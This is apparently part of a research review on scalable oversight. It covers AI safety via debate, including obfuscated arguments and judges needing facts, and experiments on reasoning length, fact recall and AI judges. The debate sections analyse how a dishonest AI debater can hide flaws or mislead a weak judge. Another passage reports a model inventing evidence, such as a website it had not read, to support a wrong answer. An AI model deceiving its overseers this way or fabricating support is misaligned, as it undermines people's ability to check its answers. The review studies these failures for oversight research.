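Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, showed that two competing debaters can in theory help a judge answer far more questions than a single prover's written argument could. To illustrate their theorem, suppose the question is whether any supplier makes a part that fits both of a factory's machines, and the facts are as follows.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
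|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | fits | does not fit |
| Supplier B | fits | fits |

Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Alice names a supplier, Bob names a machine, and the judge tries that supplier's part on that machine. Alice wins if the part fits.

Alice chooses a supplier by working out how Bob would reply. He can beat supplier A by naming machine 2, but supplier B's part fits both machines, so Alice names B and wins. This is the correct result because the answer is "yes". If B's part did not fit machine 2, Bob would have a winning reply to either supplier, and "no" would win. In both cases the judge tests only one part on one machine, although the answer depends on all four combinations.

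Each further move doubles the number of possible endings. With 20 moves there are about a million, and the judge still checks only one. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, which are easy to solve. With a written argument from one model, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With optimal debate, if the number of moves can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs can settle.

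Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and at least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that range again. After about seven rounds, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing 91 by 7 to get 13.

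### When the last claim is a bare fact

The theorem assumes that the judge can settle the last claim. The judge can divide 91 by 7 without outside information, but can't check whether a part fits a machine that way. Suppose the judge has no access to the machines, and the fit is recorded only in a catalogue that both models saw in training. Alice says that B's part fits machine 1 and Bob says that it doesn't. Neither can offer further evidence, so the judge is again left with cheap talk, now from both models.

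Irving and colleagues recognise the problem. They allow debaters to reveal small parts of something too large for the judge to read, such as a web page or an image, but only if the debaters can't falsify what they reveal. Otherwise, they note, it would be like debating whether a coin landed heads or tails without revealing the coin. In one of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed the choice to one fact, how long expedited service takes, but the judge still has to know it or look it up.

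Partial knowledge may help less than expected, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the judge's mistakes. In the supplier example, suppose the judge is right about three of the four combinations but wrongly believes that B's part does not fit machine 1. If Alice names supplier B, Bob names machine 1, and if she names A, he names machine 2. Alice loses either way, even though she is right. A randomly chosen check would hit the judge's mistake only a quarter of the time.

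Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much a judge has to look up. They count each bit that the judge reads, whether from the original input or from the debate. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $s$ steps, the judge needs at most

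$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: $\log_2 s$ to read which step Bob means, and 3 to check it. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. These figures assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The same paper proves that the judge needs direct access to the facts. Suppose one debater says that the chemist was born on 12 May and the other says 21 May. Whichever date is true, a skilled liar can say exactly what an honest debater would say if the other date were true, so the debate can read the same in both cases. A judge who does not look up the date will then give the same verdict each time and be wrong in one of the cases.

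For every bit of the input that can change the answer, the proof constructs a debate in which the judge needs that bit. So the judge reads very little, but it can't know in advance which piece it will need. A good debate cuts the number of facts the judge must look up from perhaps millions to one, which helps a great deal if the overseer has a search tool or a reliable archive. An overseer with neither may lack the one fact it still needs. Real debaters may lie less skilfully than the proof assumes, and experiments with real judges are needed to find out how much that helps.

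### When the debaters cannot find the flaw

The original theorem also assumes that the honest debater can always find its opponent's mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

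They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factors below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these must be false, but an opponent who always knew which one could use that knowledge to factor the number. So the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

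A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. The judge sees one side trust a long argument and the other suspect a hidden flaw. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 at random finds the mistake 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain why its test is easier to check. They could not find such a distinguishing feature in the physics arguments.

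Barnes and Christiano also suggest that knowledge broadly comes either from reasoning step by step or from learning and generalizing from data. Debate is designed to verify the first kind. An experienced doctor may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to break it into steps that a layperson could check. A birthday that a model learned in training is a simpler case, since there are no reasoning steps to show.

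One response to obfuscation is to make debaters write out the full argument in a form that a human could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the task is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that the full argument can be far too long to write, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

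*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again allows debaters to explore only part of the argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give low probabilities throughout, and she won't be able to show which of them is unreasonable.

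An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is unstable, while a conclusion supported by many overlapping tests can be stable. An honest Bob can beat false arguments on average with about as much computation as Alice uses. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

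In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) achieve the same for each question rather than on average. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of hitting a lie, without knowing which ones are false. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single lie would be enough to mislead the judge, and Bob would have a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

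If Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a lie at each level of a debate $d$ levels deep, he catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every branch would require examining 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

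These protocols address gaps in the debaters' knowledge but not in the judge's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. In the example from Li and colleagues, the debate ends with the judge deciding whether a particular paper is correct, and the proof treats the judge's answer as the truth. A question about a single fact can't be broken down, so the number of levels is zero and Alice's answer goes straight to the judge.

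### What debaters gain from knowing different things

Most debate theory barely addresses which facts each debater knows. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) examines how much two models can gain by combining what they know.

Young represents the ideal answer as a vector $w$ of length 1 in a high-dimensional space. Each model can express only the answers in a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. A model's best score, $K$, is the length of the projection of $w$ onto its subspace. $K$ ranges from 0, when the model can express none of what the question calls for, to 1, when it can express all of it.

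Suppose debate gives the judge access to everything that either model can express. The shadow of $w$ on the combined space then has two components at right angles: the better model's own shadow, of length $K$, and a remainder that only the other model can supply, of length $\eta$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the combined score is $\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}$, so the advantage of debate over the better model alone is

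$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K.$$

If $K$ is 0.8 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the advantage is about 0.006. If $\eta$ is 0.6, the combined score reaches 1 and the advantage is 0.2. Six times as much private knowledge thus gives about 32 times the advantage, because for small $\eta$ the advantage is roughly $\eta^2/2K$. The advantage cannot exceed $1-K$, so Young is wrong that it grows without bound as the models' knowledge diverges.

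If both models know the same things, combining their knowledge adds nothing, so $\eta = 0$ and the advantage is zero. This applies when a model debates a copy of itself, a common practice that Irving and colleagues recommend as an easy way to match the debaters' abilities.

Young assumes that the models pool their knowledge, and then shows that competition can prevent them from doing so. In a simple game, each debater can either contribute its knowledge or argue for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if both argue, and 0.2 if one contributes and the other argues. Each debater receives this score, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if it argues.

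Alice moves first, and Bob copies her choice at both values of $\lambda$ considered here. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, Alice gets 1 by contributing and 0.9 by arguing, so both contribute and the answer scores 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, she still gets 1 by contributing but 1.1 by arguing, so both argue and the answer scores only 0.7. Alice switches to arguing when $\lambda$ passes 0.3, the difference between the score when both contribute and the score when both argue. In a standard debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so the debaters have no shared score to protect. Each may still reveal facts that help its own side, but neither has a reason to help build a joint answer.

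Young also assumes that the judge scores every answer correctly, and lists this as a limitation of the model. Such a judge would have no generator–verifier gap to close. The formula therefore measures what debaters gain from knowing different things, and does not account for the judge's ignorance.

Debating a copy could still help oversight, even though the result for identical debaters is zero. Suppose two copies of a model both know the dose cap, and the judge doesn't. In Young's model the second copy adds nothing, because the first could already give the best answer and the judge would recognise it. A real judge might accept an overdose from one copy on its own, but catch it if the other pointed to the line in the prescribing information that gives the cap. This works only if the judge can read the line for itself.

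## Experiments on whether longer reasoning recovers facts a model has stored

The data-processing bound doesn't determine how many stored facts a judge can recall by thinking longer. Three studies measured this by varying how much models think before answering questions from memory. Their findings seem to conflict. Extra thinking rarely improved accuracy in one study, but in the other two it recovered many facts that the models otherwise failed to produce.

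### Giving reasoning models more time

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models had no search tool and answered questions from three benchmarks:

- SimpleQA (800 questions) asks for obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010.
- FACTS Parametric (600 questions) reflects what ordinary users want to know.
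- FRAMES (824 questions) often requires several facts at once, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

The researchers varied the amount of thinking in whatever way each model allowed. OpenAI's models have low, medium and high effort settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget, which the researchers set between 256 and 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). With the smaller open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

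Longer reasoning barely changed most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy was about the same on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved more clearly, gaining over six points on SimpleQA as its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but this was because 256 tokens were often too few for it to finish reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens didn't improve its accuracy further.

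Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions that it had declined to answer at low effort, so longer reasoning mostly made it guess more often. Grok-3 mini, from xAI, made fewer errors at high effort, but in 93% of the SimpleQA cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

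Majority voting made models more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues took 15 answers per question instead of one, accuracy stayed about the same for most of the five models tested, but all five made fewer errors. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that disappeared became "I don't know". An overseer that can pass doubtful cases to someone else would therefore do so more often with voting, whereas longer reasoning might make it do so less.

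In the earlier search experiment on 200 questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, giving GPT-5 mini more compute to think raised its accuracy only when it could also gather new evidence with a search tool.

### Telling absent facts from inaccessible ones

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested each fact in several ways to distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The experiment covered 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, with thinking on and off, and collected eight responses to every question.

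One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and asked it to continue. They also gave it the same passage followed by a question about the bassist. A fact counts as stored if the model gets either task right more than half the time without thinking.

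The recall questions came without the passage. They asked who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Paterson had formed, each in two phrasings. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four questions right more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't recall 25–33% of them. With thinking, that fell to 11–12%. In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, and only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If thinking only helped models make better guesses, it should have helped about as much with unstored facts, although those may also be harder to guess.

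| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled, even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 19% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 29% | 4% | 10% |

(The rows don't all add up to 100%, mainly because models sometimes answered correctly about facts they hadn't stored.)

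The last row is the most relevant to weak overseers. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining failures involved inaccessible facts, whereas about two thirds of the failures of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, involved absent ones. Thinking recovered only about 11% of the facts that Gemma 3 4B stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 64% for GPT-5. Size may not be the only reason, because the Gemma models had no special training in reasoning and the researchers only prompted them to think step by step. Still, the premise that most overseer errors come from missing facts looks more plausible for a small judge than for a frontier model, assuming that models fail at judging for similar reasons as they fail at answering.

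The share of inaccessible facts depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it must pass all four to count as knowing it. Without thinking, GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction, 74% in reverse, and about 65% in both. The inaccessible share was therefore about 35% by the full definition and 17% by the original direction alone.

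The storage test may also overcount stored facts, since a passage of about 100 words can contain hints. The researchers tried to exclude facts that the passage would make easy to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives away much less by supplying only the first token of the answer and leaving the model to produce the rest. It compares the results with those from supplying wrong first tokens that were equally likely beforehand.

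A bigger limitation is that all the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Even within Wikipedia, facts from less-viewed pages were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, but without thinking it could recall only 85% and 63% of those stored facts, respectively.

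Specialist facts can be far rarer than anything in Wikipedia. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched two open collections of training text for the titles of academic papers alongside their first authors' names. Papers with four citations or fewer hardly ever turned up, although the search was sensitive to formatting and would have missed some. An overseer checking a legal filing or an unusual drug interaction may need facts this rare, and there is no good reason to expect it to have stored 95% of them.

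### Switching thinking on and extending it

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they compared different things. Zhao and colleagues' main experiment compared short with long reasoning, while the other two studies compared reasoning with none. When Zhao and colleagues also tried switching thinking off, they found large effects too. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with no reasoning tokens and 41.4% at low effort, where it used an average of 477. Wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on those it attempted, then stayed at about 52% when it used ten times as many tokens, so a few hundred tokens were enough to get nearly all of the benefit.

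Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, got about 4% of SimpleQA questions right without thinking and slightly fewer with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models may not have had enough information about the answers, which would have left little for thinking to recover.

*Thinking to Recall* examined which answers a model can reach at all, with and without reasoning. It sampled 100 answers to each question from three models that can switch reasoning on or off, and estimated how often at least one of $k$ answers would be right, a measure called pass@k. The advantage from reasoning persisted and often widened as $k$ grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. However, a higher pass@k shows only that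 the model can produce the right answer, which doesn't help a judge that can't tell which of the 100 answers is right.

Most of these questions ask for a single fact, which leaves little to work out step by step. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two other explanations for why reasoning helps.

The first explanation is that a model can use the extra computation whatever the text says. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the corrected SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a benchmark built from question templates. Including the phrase only once helped less, so length mattered. But on SimpleQA the benefit grew only up to about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. The repeated phrase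 never fully matched the accuracy of real reasoning.

The second explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

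They repeated this on both benchmarks, extracting the facts from each chain of reasoning and removing any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the model a short list of these facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, even with reasoning off. This may partly explain why longer reasoning stops helping, since further thinking has less to add once a model has recalled the most useful related facts.

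Models can also learn to recall stored facts better with little extra reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions and rewarded it for correct answers. Its score on new questions from the same benchmark, TriviaQA, rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. Its SimpleQA score went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. Training can apparently improve a small model's access to common facts, but it did little for obscure ones, many of which the model may never have stored.

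### Invented details in long reasoning

Priming can also mislead a model, because what it recalls may be false. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI. At low effort, it considered several years and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed 2005, then wrote that it recalled reading this, that his CV might list it, and that the association's website did list it, though it had no access to either. By the end it was "fairly sure" of 2005, but the correct answer was 1993.

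Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers to SimpleQA questions first appeared 46% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times longer, so in absolute terms the wrong answer probably appeared later. Their finding that wrong answers kept recurring, often with invented details, is better evidence that the model was justifying its first guess.

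*Thinking to Recall* tested whether wrong answers are more common when the reasoning contains invented facts. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when the check found no false facts, compared with 26.4% when it found at least one. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Some of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with a false fact in their reasoning were still correct less often, but the difference was much smaller. Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since an earlier mistake in the attempt may have caused both.

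They also estimated that accuracy on the corrected SimpleQA would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% if a model kept only reasoning that contained facts, all of them correct. That is a useful gain, but they relied on web search to check the facts. A judge with no outside source would have to check its recollections against the same memory that produced them.

A judge may be especially prone to inventing support, because the strong model has already given it a specific answer to support. Consistent with this, Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models became more likely to accept both true and false statements with more reasoning effort. But more effort reduced the bias towards accepting in Google's Gemini 3 models, so this isn't a general effect of longer reasoning.

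### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A judge doesn't have to produce the answer, so tests of recall probably understate what it can check. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for almost every model when it had to answer from memory. When the same questions came with four options each, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. A model that can't name Paterson's band when asked may therefore still pick it out of a list.

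For specialist facts, a model can be much better at recognizing the right answer than at producing it. Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o who had written certain academic papers. For papers with two citations or fewer, it almost never named the authors correctly. But when it had to choose between the real author list and three others from the same field, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing, which corresponds to picking the right list about 84% of the time.

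Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly stores who wrote these papers but can't retrieve it. It may instead have matched the names to the topic because it knew other work by the same people. Its score fell but stayed far above chance when a wrong option replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author, so such associations probably explain part of the result. Either kind of knowledge is useful to a judge, but a judge that relies on associations is easier to mislead with a plausible wrong answer.

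How models learn facts may explain why they can recognize facts they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

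*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training a model for a specialist field. The model's score for answering TriviaQA questions from memory fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. The comparison is loose because the multiple-choice questions covered different facts.

Multiple-choice scores probably make judging look easier than it is, because the model can compare the right answer with others, while an overseer often has to accept or reject a single answer. The basketball experiment described earlier is closer to the overseer's task. If half of the proposed scores are true, GPT 5.4's rates of accepting true scores and rejecting false ones make 84% of its verdicts right. A judge that compared each proposed score with the one it recalled would be right about 75% of the time, because it would reject nearly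 all of the false scores but accept only the half of the true ones that GPT 5.4 could recall. Recognition therefore made GPT 5.4's verdicts more accurate than recall alone would have.

As in the birthday example, near misses are harder to reject than larger errors. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a given place in the US charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that place the week before or after than other songs chosen at random from the top ten. Recognition tests that use random wrong answers may therefore overstate how many of a strong model's errors its overseer would catch.

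When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer meant to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both as correct. If the same happened with a revised dose cap, a judge could state the new cap correctly and still approve a recommendation based on the old one.

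## Experiments on whether longer reasoning makes AI judges more accurate

In experiments on AI judges, longer reasoning made verdicts much more accurate in mathematics and code, but it helped less on questions of fact, and sometimes not at all. A judge is given a specific answer, often with the working that led to it, and can use extra reasoning to check that working even if it can't recall any more relevant facts.

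### Gains in mathematics and code

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The judge must find the first paragraph with an error, or report that there is none. Its score, out of 100, rewards finding errors and penalises objections to correct solutions.

Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model not specially trained for long reasoning, scored 61.2. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.5. The researchers then gave this smaller model more computation in two ways. Taking a majority vote over eight readings of each solution raised its score to 77.8. Judging every step separately, with a similar amount of computation, raised it to 78.6, and doing both raised it to 82.8. A 72-billion-parameter model specially trained to mark steps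 as right or wrong scored 78.3.

The extra computation helped a weaker judge even more on this task. A 7B model, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 54.5 with a single reading and 73.7 with both methods, close to the 32B model's score with a single reading. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in long reasoning, stayed far behind, rising only from 14.8 to 22.1 when it judged each step separately.

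In the same study, judges picked the best of several attempts at a problem, on seven benchmarks that mostly cover mathematics. Direct judges gave a score without writing any reasoning. For the same total computation, reasoning judges choosing among 8 attempts beat direct judges choosing among 64 by 4.3% to 6.6%. A set of 64 attempts is more likely to contain a right answer, so the reasoning judges must have been much better at recognising one.

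Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested still smaller judges on a wider range of tasks. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can either reason before giving a verdict or give it straight away. Each item in the RewardBench benchmark pairs a better response with a worse one, and the judge has to pick the better one. The researchers also tried to help judges that don't reason first by combining three verdicts, supplying a reference answer written by the stronger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or supplying a rubric (a list of grading criteria). The table gives the 4B judge's accuracy in per cent.

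| Type of item | No thinking | Three verdicts combined | Reference answer | Rubric | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

Averaged over the four types, thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computation. Combining three verdicts tripled the computation and raised accuracy by about one point. One longer chain of reasoning was therefore a much better use of compute than several short ones, probably because the judge made similar mistakes in all three verdicts.

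Some of the gain from thinking came from reducing bias. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, and checked whether the 4B judge kept its verdict. It kept its verdict about 85% of the time without thinking and 91% with it. So when thinking improves a judge's performance, the judge had not necessarily been reasoning badly about the facts.

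### Where the gains fade

Thinking raised the 4B judge's score by 19 points on mathematics and code but by only 3.5 on safety items, which test whether a response refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The 1.7B judge gained 21 points on mathematics and code and 0.1 on safety, but a rubric raised its safety score by 13 points. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety being a matter of policy, with specific criteria for what counts as a proper refusal. A rubric helps because a judge can apply someone else's policy once it has been given the criteria, but can't work them out by thinking harder.

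The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not benefit in the same way. It scored 48% on safety items with and without thinking, and the rubric lowered this to 44%. On hard chat items it stayed below 50%, the score expected from guessing. But thinking raised its score on mathematics and code from 52% to 70%, so even a very weak judge can benefit from it.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes more broadly, testing Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The judges again had to pick the better of two responses. On all three benchmarks, reasoning brought the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and coding. On knowledge and safety items, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

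JudgeBench is the most informative of the three about judges that lack relevant facts. Of its 620 items, 308 test knowledge, using college-level questions from 14 disciplines such as law and chemistry, with up to ten answer options. Another 90 come from mathematics competitions and 73 from programming contests. The knowledge items are hard, so it is unlikely that the gains on them were small because the judges already knew nearly everything. But some physics and chemistry questions also require calculation, so the category does not test recall alone.

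Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases to see why the effect varied. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. In factual recall and short question answering, the judge usually gave the same verdict with and without longer reasoning. This could mean either that the judge already knew the fact or that it didn't know it and reasoning couldn't supply it, and these have opposite implications for oversight. In a few cases, longer reasoning made the verdict worse by introducing irrelevant considerations.

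Their non-reasoning judges also wrote a short explanation before each verdict, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. In the recall experiments, GPT-5 got nearly all of the benefit of thinking from a few hundred tokens. If the same holds for judges, writing a short explanation may have let them recall many of the facts that thinking can recover, leaving little for longer reasoning to add.

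Zhang and colleagues then trained a small router network to decide which items needed the longer reasoning. On data similar to its training data, the router matched and often beat a judge that always reasoned, using about half the compute. It could beat that judge only because reasoning had turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. When they instead asked the 4B judge whether an item needed reasoning, it answered yes for nearly every item. A judge that can't identify when more reasoning would help is also unlikely to identify when it should look for a missing fact instead.

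### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

If missing knowledge causes many of a judge's errors, the judge should do worse on questions it can't answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 1,200 answers that six models gave to 200 questions. They used 160 new questions on business and finance, and 40 from the mathematics and reasoning parts of an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked every answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers without a clear majority verdict.

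Five of the models then acted as judges. They reasoned before each verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts, so they already used a fair amount of test-time compute. Krumdick and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If a judge and the analysts agree on 80 answers out of 100, and chance alone would produce 50 agreements, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

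The next table covers the pairwise task, in which the judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer and picks the correct one. The judge has either no reference, its own answer to the question, or a correct answer that a person wrote or corrected.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
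| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

A judge can also use extra computation by writing its own answer first. This raised agreement for all five models on questions the judge could answer, but agreement fell for all five on questions it could not. Each drop was within the margin of error, but there was no sign of improvement. A correct reference then restored most of the lost agreement.

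Questions that a judge can't answer are probably harder in other ways too. For example, their wrong answers may be more plausible and harder for anyone to tell from the right ones. Giving the judge a correct reference partly tests this. With one, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the questions it had failed and 0.86 on the others. Comparing answers with a known solution was not much harder on the failed questions, so most of their difficulty came from not having the solution.

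A judge's ability to answer a question does not fully determine how well it grades other answers to that question. Without any reference, GPT-4o graded better than chance on questions it had failed, so it could sometimes recognise a correct answer that it couldn't produce. Qwen 2.5 7B graded poorly even on questions it could answer. Its agreement on these was only 0.12, and rose to 0.45 once it had its own answer to compare with. It evidently had the knowledge to judge many of these answers but did not use it, which makes those errors reasoning-bound.

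### How far a reference can replace a stronger judge

A good reference can make up for a large difference in ability between judges, but whether it does depends on the task and on the information each judge has. When judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. In the pairwise task, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.56, which beat GPT-4o without a reference (0.47) but not GPT-4o with its own answers (0.64).

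The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and wrote that the points formed no triangle. The true area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would mark correct answers wrong.

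One experiment measured the harm from wrong references by giving judges deliberately incorrect ones on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, and 0.69 when people wrote the references, but this difference was not statistically significant. A model can therefore write the references, provided that someone knows whether they are correct.

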